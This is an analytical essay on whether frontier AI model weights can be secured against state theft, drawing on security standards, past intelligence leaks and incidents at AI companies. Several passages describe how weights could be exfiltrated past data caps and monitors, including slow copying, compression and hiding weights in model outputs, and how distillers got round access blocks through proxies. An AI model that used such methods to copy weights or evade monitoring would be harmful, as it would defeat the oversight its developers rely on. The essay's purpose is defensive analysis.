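This is the impossibility version of the claim, with r set at 20 per cent. Even if jbash is right, theft need not be likely. If the best possible defence left a 25 per cent chance of theft, that would exceed r, but the attackers would still probably fail. No doubt jbash thinks the real chance is much higher, but gave no figure. An argument that theft is inevitable would have to show that the chance is close to 100 per cent whatever the defence.

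The reasons jbash briefly gave were that the weights file is in use and that RAND's list omits many standard spying techniques. The best case for the impossibility version develops both points and adds that intelligence agencies have failed to protect their own hacking tools.

### Weights must be readable while the model runs

A company can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to do arithmetic with them to run the model. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), this requires fully decrypting them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, would avoid this, but it is not yet practical for large models. So a readable copy of the weights exists whenever the model is running.

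The usual remedy, as in the draft SL5 standard, is to decrypt the weights only inside a protected area of a chip that the host computer cannot read. But according to *AI Security Priorities*, even the most advanced systems of this kind depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. If an attacker had an independent 2 per cent chance of breaking each of 30 components, the chance of breaking at least one would be about 45 per cent. With a 0.2 per cent chance for each, it would be about 6 per cent. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how secure the components are and how many a designer can remove.

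The agenda proposes removing most of them. Its "secure weight module", a more detailed version of the device RAND suggested in 2024, would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. The weights would sit in write-once memory, and the fixed connections to the area for inputs and answers could not carry weights. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that such a simple device has the right security properties, though such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary AI chip. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states needs another 18 months to four years of development, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

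A sealed device can hold a readable copy of the weights without letting a thief read it. RAND modelled its device on hardware security modules, which already use secrets without exposing them. The comparison is imperfect because those modules are fairly simple, while the AI version would need something close to a full AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The device would also not protect an unprotected backup kept elsewhere. The argument gives good reason to think that weights in use will stay exposed until better hardware exists, but not that such hardware is impossible to build.

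### The attacker needs only one route

jbash's complaint that RAND's list leaves out some techniques matters because a defender has to guard against hackers, dishonest employees, altered equipment and burglars, while an attacker can choose whichever works.

The number of routes matters less than the number of barriers on each. Suppose an attacker can try 50 routes, each with three independent barriers, and has a 30 per cent chance of getting past any one barrier. Each route has a 2.7 per cent chance of working, but the chance that at least one of the 50 works is about 75 per cent. With six barriers on every route, that chance falls below 4 per cent. This calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, which is as doubtful here as it is for RAND's eight layers.

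Some barriers, such as the cap on outgoing data in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, also work against techniques that nobody has thought of. The defender can even have the advantage once an intruder is inside, because a thief who copies weights slowly has to avoid detection every day until the copy is complete. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed daily chance of detection. If that chance were 1 per cent, a thief who needed 185 days to copy a 2-terabyte model at 1 megabit per second would have about a 16 per cent chance of finishing undetected. If compression cut the job to 12 days, the thief's chance would rise to about 89 per cent. A defender who sets a cap without allowing for compression could therefore lose most of this advantage.

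A thief might also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes detecting this by measuring how far answers depart from what the model should have produced. This check also limits how much data anyone could hide.

The one-route argument proves that a defender can never reduce the chance of theft to zero. But the definition of state-proof security in the LessWrong exchange allows a 10 to 20 per cent chance of theft, and the argument doesn't rule out reducing the risk to that level.

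### Intelligence agencies have lost their own secret tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. The first files were mostly installation scripts, settings for the servers that control hacked machines, and programs for breaking into particular routers and firewalls, according to Schneier on Security's *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* (2016). SecurityWeek's *Mystery of NSA Leak Lingers as Stolen Document Case Winds Up* reports that the American government believes North Korea and Russia later used the stolen tools to attack businesses, hospitals and cities.

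Nobody has publicly established how the group got the NSA tools. According to a Reuters report carried by Fortune in September 2016, investigators were focusing on the theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (Schneier on Security, 2017), the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that Russia was responsible, because a state would have gained more by keeping the tools secret. Fifteen months into the investigation, officials still did not know whether they were dealing with a hack, an insider or both, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*.

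Much more is known about Vault 7, the name WikiLeaks gave to the CIA hacking tools it began to publish in March 2017. The thief was Joshua Schulte, a software developer in the CIA unit that built them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reports in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* that the CIA withdrew his administrator privileges in April 2016 after catching him misusing them, but he had secretly left an administrator session open. He used it to restore his privileges, copy the unit's archives from the backups and delete hundreds of log files.

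The CIA did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced the leak almost a year later. The agency's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) acknowledges that if the thief had passed the files to a hostile state instead of publishing them, the CIA might still not have known.

Both agencies had money, vetted staff, legal powers and strong reasons to protect these tools. Their failure makes it natural to doubt that anyone can protect a model. Like the theft of federal personnel records, the leaks are a strong reason not to assume that weights would be safe in government hands. They also support another of jbash's complaints, that documents defining security levels tend to equate security with following a policy. The network Schulte stole from was certified and accredited, and it met all the CIA's requirements at the time.

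But those requirements were weak. Users shared administrator passwords, nobody monitored what they did, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. The task force thought that monitoring and properly auditing the servers could have deterred or detected the theft, and might have prevented it. It blamed a culture that had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing them. The theft is good evidence that an organisation under pressure will neglect security even when it knows better than most what attackers can do, but it is poor evidence about a system that has the missing controls and many more.

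Neither leak is a confirmed case of a state defeating a strong defence. Prosecutors said Schulte acted out of revenge, and the source of the NSA tools is unknown. If the theory about the careless operative is right, the tools were outside the NSA's own network when the thieves found them. An agency has to take that risk because it uses hacking tools on other people's computers. A developer can keep its weights in one building, although companies that sell access to their models usually keep copies in many.

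The rate of failure is also hard to estimate from famous leaks, because the public seldom hears about secrets that stayed secret or thefts by spies who kept quiet. If an agency lost tools on this scale once a decade on average, the chance of a loss in any two-year period would be about 18 per cent, which is within the limit set in the LessWrong exchange. The true rate may be higher, since some thefts go unnoticed.

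### How the leaked files compare with model weights

The CIA could only estimate how much Schulte took, and its estimate covers a wide range. Another insider, the NSA contractor Harold Martin, had taken secret material home. Two weeks after the Shadow Brokers appeared, federal agents found it in his house, his car and an unlocked shed. The authorities never publicly linked him to the Shadow Brokers leak, which continued after his arrest.

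| Material | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| CIA files that Schulte stole | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes |
| CIA "Gold" folder of finished tools, which WikiLeaks probably did not get | Several terabytes |
| Material found with Martin, dating from 1996 to 2016 | 50 terabytes |
| Weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each | 2 terabytes |
| The same weights, compressed 16 to 100 times | 20 to 125 gigabytes |

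The table omits the NSA files because the accounts above do not give their size, but scripts and exploits are usually far smaller than a frontier model.

Given these figures, the size of the weights alone would not prevent their theft. Schulte may have taken 17 times as much data as a trillion-parameter model contains. Even the lowest estimate of what he took is larger than the compressed version of such a model, if a thief could compress it that far without ruining it.

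The comparison does not settle whether size would protect weights behind a strict cap, because Schulte did not face one and could use removable drives. The Gold folder is the most relevant item. The CIA concluded, with only moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have it, partly because its size made it harder to export, even from a network with such lax rules. The folder was also better protected, and WikiLeaks was publishing older versions of tools that the folder contained in newer form. However, prosecutors later said that Schulte had copied the unit's entire tool development archives. The folder is therefore at most a hint that size and protection work well together.

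### Whether adequate security would shut a company down

When someone asked what developers should do instead, jbash favored preparing for the consequences of theft. jbash argued that adequate security, if it was possible at all, would more or less shut a company down, and a rival without it would take the company's place. jbash also predicted that nobody would adopt RAND's measures, particularly isolating networks and controlling suppliers, but did not deny that they were needed.

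This is a different claim from the one about two years of protection. A defence can work even if it bankrupts the company using it, so the objection is a form of the private-firm version. If the impossibility version were true, the objection would be redundant. Much of the objection is weaker still. Losing to a less careful rival is the collective action problem that Anthropic described when it changed its policy, and a rule binding both companies would ease it. The adoption prediction is about what companies will choose to do. A government that wanted a model for its own use, and had no customers to lose, might accept restrictions that would ruin a business.

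Another LessWrong commenter thought that attackers have an extreme advantage over any system that needs internet access or that thousands of people can enter. The draft SL5 standard would remove both conditions, but only for models that a company keeps off the market. How much this would hurt the company depends partly on engineering. *AI Security Priorities* advises designers of a secure weight module to aim for a performance loss below 10 per cent, which a company could survive, but nobody has built such a module to see whether the target is realistic.

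The advice to prepare for theft does not depend on the claim that theft is impossible to prevent. It would still be sensible if companies could protect their weights but were unlikely to do so in time. It would be sensible even if they met the LessWrong standard, because a 10 to 20 per cent chance of losing such a model is a large risk.

### What would count as evidence of impossibility

The most persuasive evidence that no security could be enough would be a full SL5 system that skilled test attackers defeated repeatedly. A few tests would be enough to discredit a particular system. If each attack had a 20 per cent chance of success, three independent attacks would all succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

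Such a result would be more striking because the testers would be weaker than the real attacker. According to *AI Security Priorities*, no commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 operation. Some of its contributors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells such tests and has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. To compensate, the agenda recommends giving testers insiders' passwords, physical access and full knowledge of the system. If a team won with those advantages, it would show what happens after a state obtains them, but someone would still have to estimate how often a state would obtain them.

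The impossibility version covers every possible defence, so defeating one system would not establish it. Engineers might fix the flaw and stop the next attack. The case would become strong if attackers kept succeeding after repairs and against systems of different designs, especially if they succeeded for the same reason each time. For example, they might find that any chip fast enough to run a frontier model gives off signals that reveal its weights, however well it is shielded. Proof that a state had stolen weights from a working SL5 facility would also be strong evidence, though the state would have good reason to hide the theft.

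## What has been stolen or copied from AI companies so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier developer's unreleased weights. People have taken chip designs and staff discussions from AI companies, used a restricted model without permission, and leaked one set of Meta's weights. Chinese companies have also copied the abilities of American models through distillation. These incidents support the not-yet version of the claim but cannot support the impossibility or private-firm versions, because none of the attackers faced a defence at SL4 or SL5.

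| Target and date | What they took | Who took it | State involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and data centres | An employee, Linwei Ding | A judge found too little evidence |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Details of its technology from staff discussions | An unidentified hacker | OpenAI believed there was none |
| Meta, March 2023 | Weights of the first Llama models | An unidentified leaker | No public evidence |
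| Anthropic, 2026 | Use of its models, but no weights | Contractors at outside vendors | No public evidence |
| Several American developers, since late 2024 | Billions of tokens of model output | Six Chinese companies | American agencies think the government was "likely" aware |

### An engineer's theft from Google

Ding's case has the fullest public record because it went to trial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded the pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's specialised AI chips, a network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets.

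During those months, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official said he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". But on 20 August the trial judge overturned part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the trade-secret counts but found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that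 the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

The American government still treats the theft as a foreign policy matter. In October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction, so they do not settle whether the Chinese state was involved. Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

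Even a conviction for economic espionage would not have shown that China ordered the theft, because the law does not require proof that the foreign government asked for it. Much of the prosecution's evidence concerned what Ding offered the state. For example, he had applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, which encourages people to bring their skills to China. Such programmes could encourage thefts that no official ordered.

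RAND would class an employee acting alone as an OC3 attacker at most, and SL3 should stop such insiders. The case is therefore evidence that Google's controls on documents were weak in 2022 and 2023, when one employee kept uploading secrets for about 11 months. A cap on outgoing data would not have helped much, since 2,000 pages take up far less space than a model's weights.

### Intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic

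In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article republished by The Star and based on two unnamed sources. OpenAI's executives thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to any foreign state.

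The executives' belief that a private individual was responsible is the only public evidence about who did it. OpenAI did not inform the FBI, which might have had secret information to compare with the company's. A foreign intelligence officer would try to look like a private individual. The executives may well have been right, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked.

Anthropic's incident involved Mythos Preview, a model it had announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from general release. It restricted the model because of its hacking abilities, according to an April story in The Next Web (2026). That month, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to rate and test its models, had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. An API key is a code that lets a program send requests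 to a model. The key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them.

Press reports from the same month probably describe the same incident. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a group including a contractor guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. If this was the same incident, a leak at one supplier helped people misuse access at another.

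Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken weights or customer data. Cutting off access ended the misuse because the model was still running on computers the company controlled. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept using the model after Anthropic revoked the key.

Other people may also have been able to do what the contractors did. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April. An intelligence service could have placed someone at a vendor this way, although there is no public evidence that one did.

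Companies also expose secrets by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, because of a packaging error, according to *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Any government could then have read the code without breaking into Anthropic's systems.

### The leak of Meta's Llama weights

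The Llama leak involved model weights. In February 2023 Meta announced its first Llama models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board, a link to a downloadable copy. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, so its weights took up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Meta had already given copies to people outside the company and was relying on them not to pass the weights on. The leaker did not need to get past the defences around Meta's own copy, and a state that wanted the weights could download them once they were public. The leak shows that a developer cannot recall weights once others have them, but not how hard it is to take weights that a company keeps to itself.

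### Distillation by six Chinese companies

The American government has made much more specific accusations about distillation. In an April 2026 White House memorandum, science adviser Michael Kratsios accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports.

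In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of running distillation campaigns. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says the companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. Their targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

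According to the agencies, the companies got around American restrictions by sending requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a model's developer blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The agencies also say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

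The agencies say the extraction happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they follow the usual convention of American intelligence analysts, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Saying that the government knew about the extraction is also a much weaker accusation than saying that it directed it, since a government can know what companies are doing without planning or paying for it. The advisory therefore supports the view that China tolerates the copying of American AI, but it does not describe an intelligence operation against a developer.

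Some of the details look wrong or need explaining. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025, so they may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has released publicly. These problems do not undermine the main accusation, which also fits what the companies have reported.

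How much the Chinese companies gained is less certain. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think it substantially reduced their costs and development time. Two months earlier, Sokhansanj (2026) had argued in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that nobody knew how much it contributed. Anthropic reported in February that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of these exchanges and MiniMax for 13 million, yet DeepSeek's models were among China's best. This is a fair reason to doubt the agencies' view, but DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models, and Anthropic could not count those exchanges.

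### Why distillation is not weight theft

A distiller has only a model's answers to work from. The model itself, as Sokhansanj points out, remains a black box.

At just under 17 bits per token, 10 billion tokens of a model's answers would take up about 21 gigabytes, or roughly 1 per cent of the 2 terabytes that a trillion-parameter model's weights occupy. Those answers would not include any of the weights, so the distiller would still have to pay to train a new model, which may be worse than the original. A thief with the weights could run the original immediately.

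Distillation also requires different defences from weight theft. The agencies advise developers to watch for suspicious patterns of use and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Neither measure would stop an intruder who had reached the stored weights. Successful distillation is therefore almost no evidence of how well a company guards its weights.

Distillation may still weaken a state's motive to steal weights, but mainly for models that the state's companies can query. The Cipher Brief argues that unreleased models, which developers use internally, will become attractive targets as China catches up. A thief could also steal a large unreleased model and distill it into smaller ones that need fewer chips.

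Restricting access to an unreleased model does not completely prevent distillation either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful only if it uses roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in risky abilities. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in two weeks would take about 700 a day. There is no public evidence that the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview tried this, but someone with similar access could have.

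### What the silence about weight theft is worth

The Financial Times story of December 2026, as Faisal relays it, concerned the danger to the companies' models "if stolen". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) also reports inadequate protection rather than a theft. The lack of a reported theft is weak evidence that no state has stolen any frontier weights, unless a theft would probably have become public.

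Let q be the probability that someone gave to a theft before considering the silence, and d the probability that a theft would have become public by now. Assuming that nobody would have confirmed a theft that did not happen, Bayes' rule gives

P(theft, given no public report) = q(1 − d) ÷ [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)].

Suppose we initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that a theft has happened, and a 30 per cent chance that a theft would become public. The chance that a theft happened and stayed secret is then 35 per cent, and the chance that none happened is 50 per cent. If no theft has become public, the probability that one happened is 35/85, or about 41 per cent, which is only 9 percentage points below the initial estimate.

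| Chance that a theft would have become public | Belief after silence, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 74% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% | 44% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

Silence is strong evidence against a theft only if a theft would almost certainly have become public. The 30 per cent is an assumption that combines the chance that someone would notice a theft with the chance that the news would then become public. Chances of 60 and 50 per cent, for example, would give 30 per cent. Raising the first to 90 per cent would increase d to 45 per cent and lower a 50 per cent belief that a theft has happened to about 35 per cent.

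The known incidents give some reason to keep both figures low. Anthropic learned of the contractors' access from an outside tip, and the CIA learned that it had lost its hacking tools only when WikiLeaks announced the leak. A state that had stolen weights would probably keep quiet. OpenAI noticed its 2023 breach and told its staff that April, but its executives decided not to announce it, partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The public did not find out until July 2024.

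Companies and governments may be more open about thefts of weights than OpenAI was about its breach. OpenAI's executives stayed silent partly because they did not think the breach threatened national security, which would be hard to claim if a state stole their best model. Anthropic now publishes incidents in its risk reports, and American agencies have named Chinese companies. But an agency might keep a theft secret to avoid revealing how it found out. And all the incidents described here eventually became public, so they are no guide to what share of thefts stays secret.

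Thefts may also take time to become public. If a theft had only a 5 per cent chance of becoming public within its first few months, the lack of a public report would lower the estimated probability of a recent theft only from 50 per cent to about 49 per cent. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against thefts several years ago, when the models were less valuable, than against thefts of the newest models.

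If no theft has happened, states may have tried and failed, or they may not have tried very hard. Only failed attempts would be evidence that the defences work.

### Weak controls and untested defences

States may not have had much reason to steal weights until recently. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. Less than two years later, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Even if somebody could establish that theft was rare before then, that would be a poor guide to the next few years.

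State hackers steal valuable technology from private companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. The victim was not a frontier AI developer, but the case makes it more plausible that a state would steal a whole model if it wanted one.

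The incidents at AI companies support the not-yet version because the people responsible needed so few resources. An intelligence service could recruit an engineer in Ding's position, or get someone hired by a vendor. This fits the reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. But the support is indirect, because there is no evidence that the intruders at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic reached any weights. Companies may guard weights more closely than documents and messages.

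An incident would support the private-firm version only if the company had done everything a private firm could and still failed. The known failures seem to be ones a private firm could have prevented. Anthropic closed the contractors' route on the day it learned of it, and Google could have watched for uploads to personal accounts without an intelligence service's help.

The record is also poor evidence for the impossibility version. None of these companies had built an SL5 defence, so the incidents would have been about equally likely whether or not such a defence could work. By the same rule applied to the silence, they should not change a person's estimate.

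## The AI 2027 scenario and how the claim depends on the time allowed

No state theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, so the claim that one will happen relies on forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), the best-known forecast, is a scenario in which China steals the weights of the leading American model in February 2027. The claim that states will "eventually" steal frontier weights gives no date, which makes it harder to check and can also make it much less important.

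### The theft in the scenario

The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain is at SL2 on RAND's security scale in early 2026 and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. DeepCent is then about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the weights with help from its spies, "but perhaps only once", because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that they may no longer be able to steal.

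In AI 2027, China waits to steal the weights of Agent-2, which can triple the speed at which OpenBrain finds better training methods. With an insider's help, the operation takes less than two hours. A monitoring program detects the unusual transfer but doesn't prevent the theft. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. By October 2027, when the story splits into two endings, China has not obtained the weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4. DeepCent is still two months behind, mainly because it has far fewer chips. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails.

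*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's co-authors, puts OpenBrain's weights at security level 3 when China takes them, level 4 by August 2027 and level 5 by December. Dean borrows RAND's classes of attacker but, unlike RAND, defines the levels with a probability and a time period. To qualify for a level, a company must have a 95 per cent chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker from taking the weights in under two months.

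Dean does not give a probability for the theft. The nearest thing to one is a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in November 2024. Of these, 21 agreed that a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights" from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. The resulting 78 per cent is the share of people who agreed, not the chance of a theft. A respondent could have agreed whether they put that chance at 55 per cent or 99. People who attend such workshops may also be more worried than other security experts.

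### What can be checked

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague compared the scenario with actual events and estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. If everything slipped in proportion, the theft would move from February 2027 to some time between spring and late autumn of that year.

They thought the six-month Chinese lag was about right. In the scenario, China begins merging its AI companies into a national project in mid-2026, but they had seen no sign of this. A government that has not yet made AI a national priority has less reason to mount a top-priority operation to steal weights. They also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic deserved an SL3 rating, since neither was secure against its own AI agents, though they acknowledged that the weights might be better protected than the rest. The December reviews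 put both companies at or just below SL3, close to what the scenario assumed.

The forecasters have also changed their dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Even in 2025, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year for the most dramatic events, but the midpoint of its estimates was later. The group seems not to have changed its mind about the theft, since China again steals Agent-2 in its later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

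These comparisons are possible because the scenario gives dates and security levels. The workshop poll also has a deadline, so respondents who agreed with its statement will be wrong if no state has stolen frontier weights by the start of 2030. The claim that states will "eventually" steal them has no deadline. One theft would prove it, but however many years passed without one, its defenders could say the theft was still to come.

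Even if the claim has a deadline, a theft could stay secret past it. In a second poll that Dean cites, ten people put the chance that the American government would discover a 2027 theft within a month at 47 per cent on average, so a year without news of one would be only modest evidence against the scenario.

### How a yearly risk adds up

Suppose the chance of a theft is p in every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

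1 − (1 − p)^T.

The LessWrong standard allows a risk of 10 to 20 per cent over two years. Solving the formula for p gives a yearly risk of 5.1 to 10.6 per cent. The table shows what happens if that yearly risk continues.

| Period | If the risk is 10% over two years | If the risk is 20% over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.5% | 7% |
| 2 years | 10% | 20% |
| 5 years | 23% | 43% |
| 10 years | 41% | 67% |
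| 20 years | 65% | 89% |
| 50 years | 93% | 99.6% |

So two people can accept the same yearly risk and still disagree about whether theft is "inevitable", because one is thinking about the next model and the other about the next half-century. The cumulative risk passes 95 per cent only after about 57 years at the lower yearly rate and 27 years at the higher one.

The same calculation shows that a security level that seems close to perfect over the two months in Dean's definition may not be over two years. A company that exactly met level 5 would have a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights to each two-month operation. If a state ran twelve such operations in a row over two years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 per cent, and the company would fail the LessWrong standard by a wide margin. This estimate is probably too high, since a state has few top-priority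 operations and cannot plan a fresh, independent one every two months.

### What near-certainty assumes

The formula tends towards 100 per cent because p never changes. That requires a defence that never gets much better and a thief who never gives up. If the risk varies from year to year, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…,

where p₁ is the risk in the first year, and so on. As long as no single year makes theft certain, this approaches 100 per cent only if the yearly risks, added together, grow without limit. Each row below starts with a risk of 10 per cent in the first year.

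| Yearly risk | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | Approaches 100% |
| Stays at 10% for five years, then the thief gives up | 19% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Halves every year | 14.5% | 18% | 19% | About 19% |
| Falls slowly: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 14.5% | 21% | 26% | Approaches 100% |
| Doubles every year, up to 90% | 28% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Approaches 100% |

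If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each year, the yearly figures add up to 20 per cent, so the total chance of theft can never exceed that. If the risk falls more slowly, as 10 per cent divided by the number of the year, theft is mathematically certain eventually. But the total chance takes more than 500 years to reach one half, so the time-horizon version of the claim would be true without being useful to policymakers.

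The bottom row should worry developers most. If attackers improve faster than defenders, a risk of theft that looks tolerable this year becomes a near certainty within five years. Someone who believes this can expect theft without assuming a long time horizon.

Some evidence supports the bottom row. Anthropic has said that models are improving faster than its defences. Cheap AI also now does some of an attacker's work. According to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights.

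Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. Even if they don't find the flaws first, some of their best measures, such as an air gap or a strict cap on outgoing data, can cut the risk sharply in a single step. Dean forecasts that the American government will react to the theft by making security a top priority, that the company will go from level 3 to level 5 in about a year, and that conditions will start to favour the defender by 2028. The risk in his forecast therefore peaks and then falls, which does not support the time-horizon version of the claim.

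Dean's forecast may be optimistic. The ten people in the second poll gave, on average, only a 41.5 per cent chance that a very large American data centre would meet SL5 before 2028, and Dean adjusted this upward because the government in the scenario takes AI so seriously. Nobody has measured the yearly risk of theft for a real company, let alone how that risk is changing. The evidence from 2026 gives some reason to fear theft in the next few years, but it cannot show what the risk will be in 2040.

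### How long stolen weights stay useful

A model's weights are worth stealing only until an equally good model is available without theft. The time open-weight models take to match a closed model gives one estimate of this period, because a state can download an open-weight model.

Several groups measured the lag in 2026. Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, ran tests in five fields. AISI, its British counterpart, tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had achieved. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

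| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter comparison |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
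| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The lag also depends on the task. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in hacking ability to one from February 2026.

These figures run from three to ten months. The longer ones may be more accurate for general ability, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public tests. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because it can score only models with enough published results, and leading companies do not always release their best models. A reasonable guess is that a frontier model loses most of its value to a thief about half a year after release, give or take several months.

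The useful life of stolen weights also includes the time before the model's release. If a company used a model internally for three months and open-weight models caught up six months after its release, the weights would be useful for nine months. A thief who needed eight months to get in would have one month left to use them.

OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how model weights become less worth stealing over time. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version a score of 126 on its index. In December 2024 DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which scores 133. Stealing GPT-4 in 2025 would have made the claim about inevitable theft true, but the thief would have obtained a worse model than one anybody could download. The thief might still have learned something about how OpenAI built GPT-4, or found weaknesses that newer models shared, but would have missed the main benefit of stealing it, a capability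 that others lacked.

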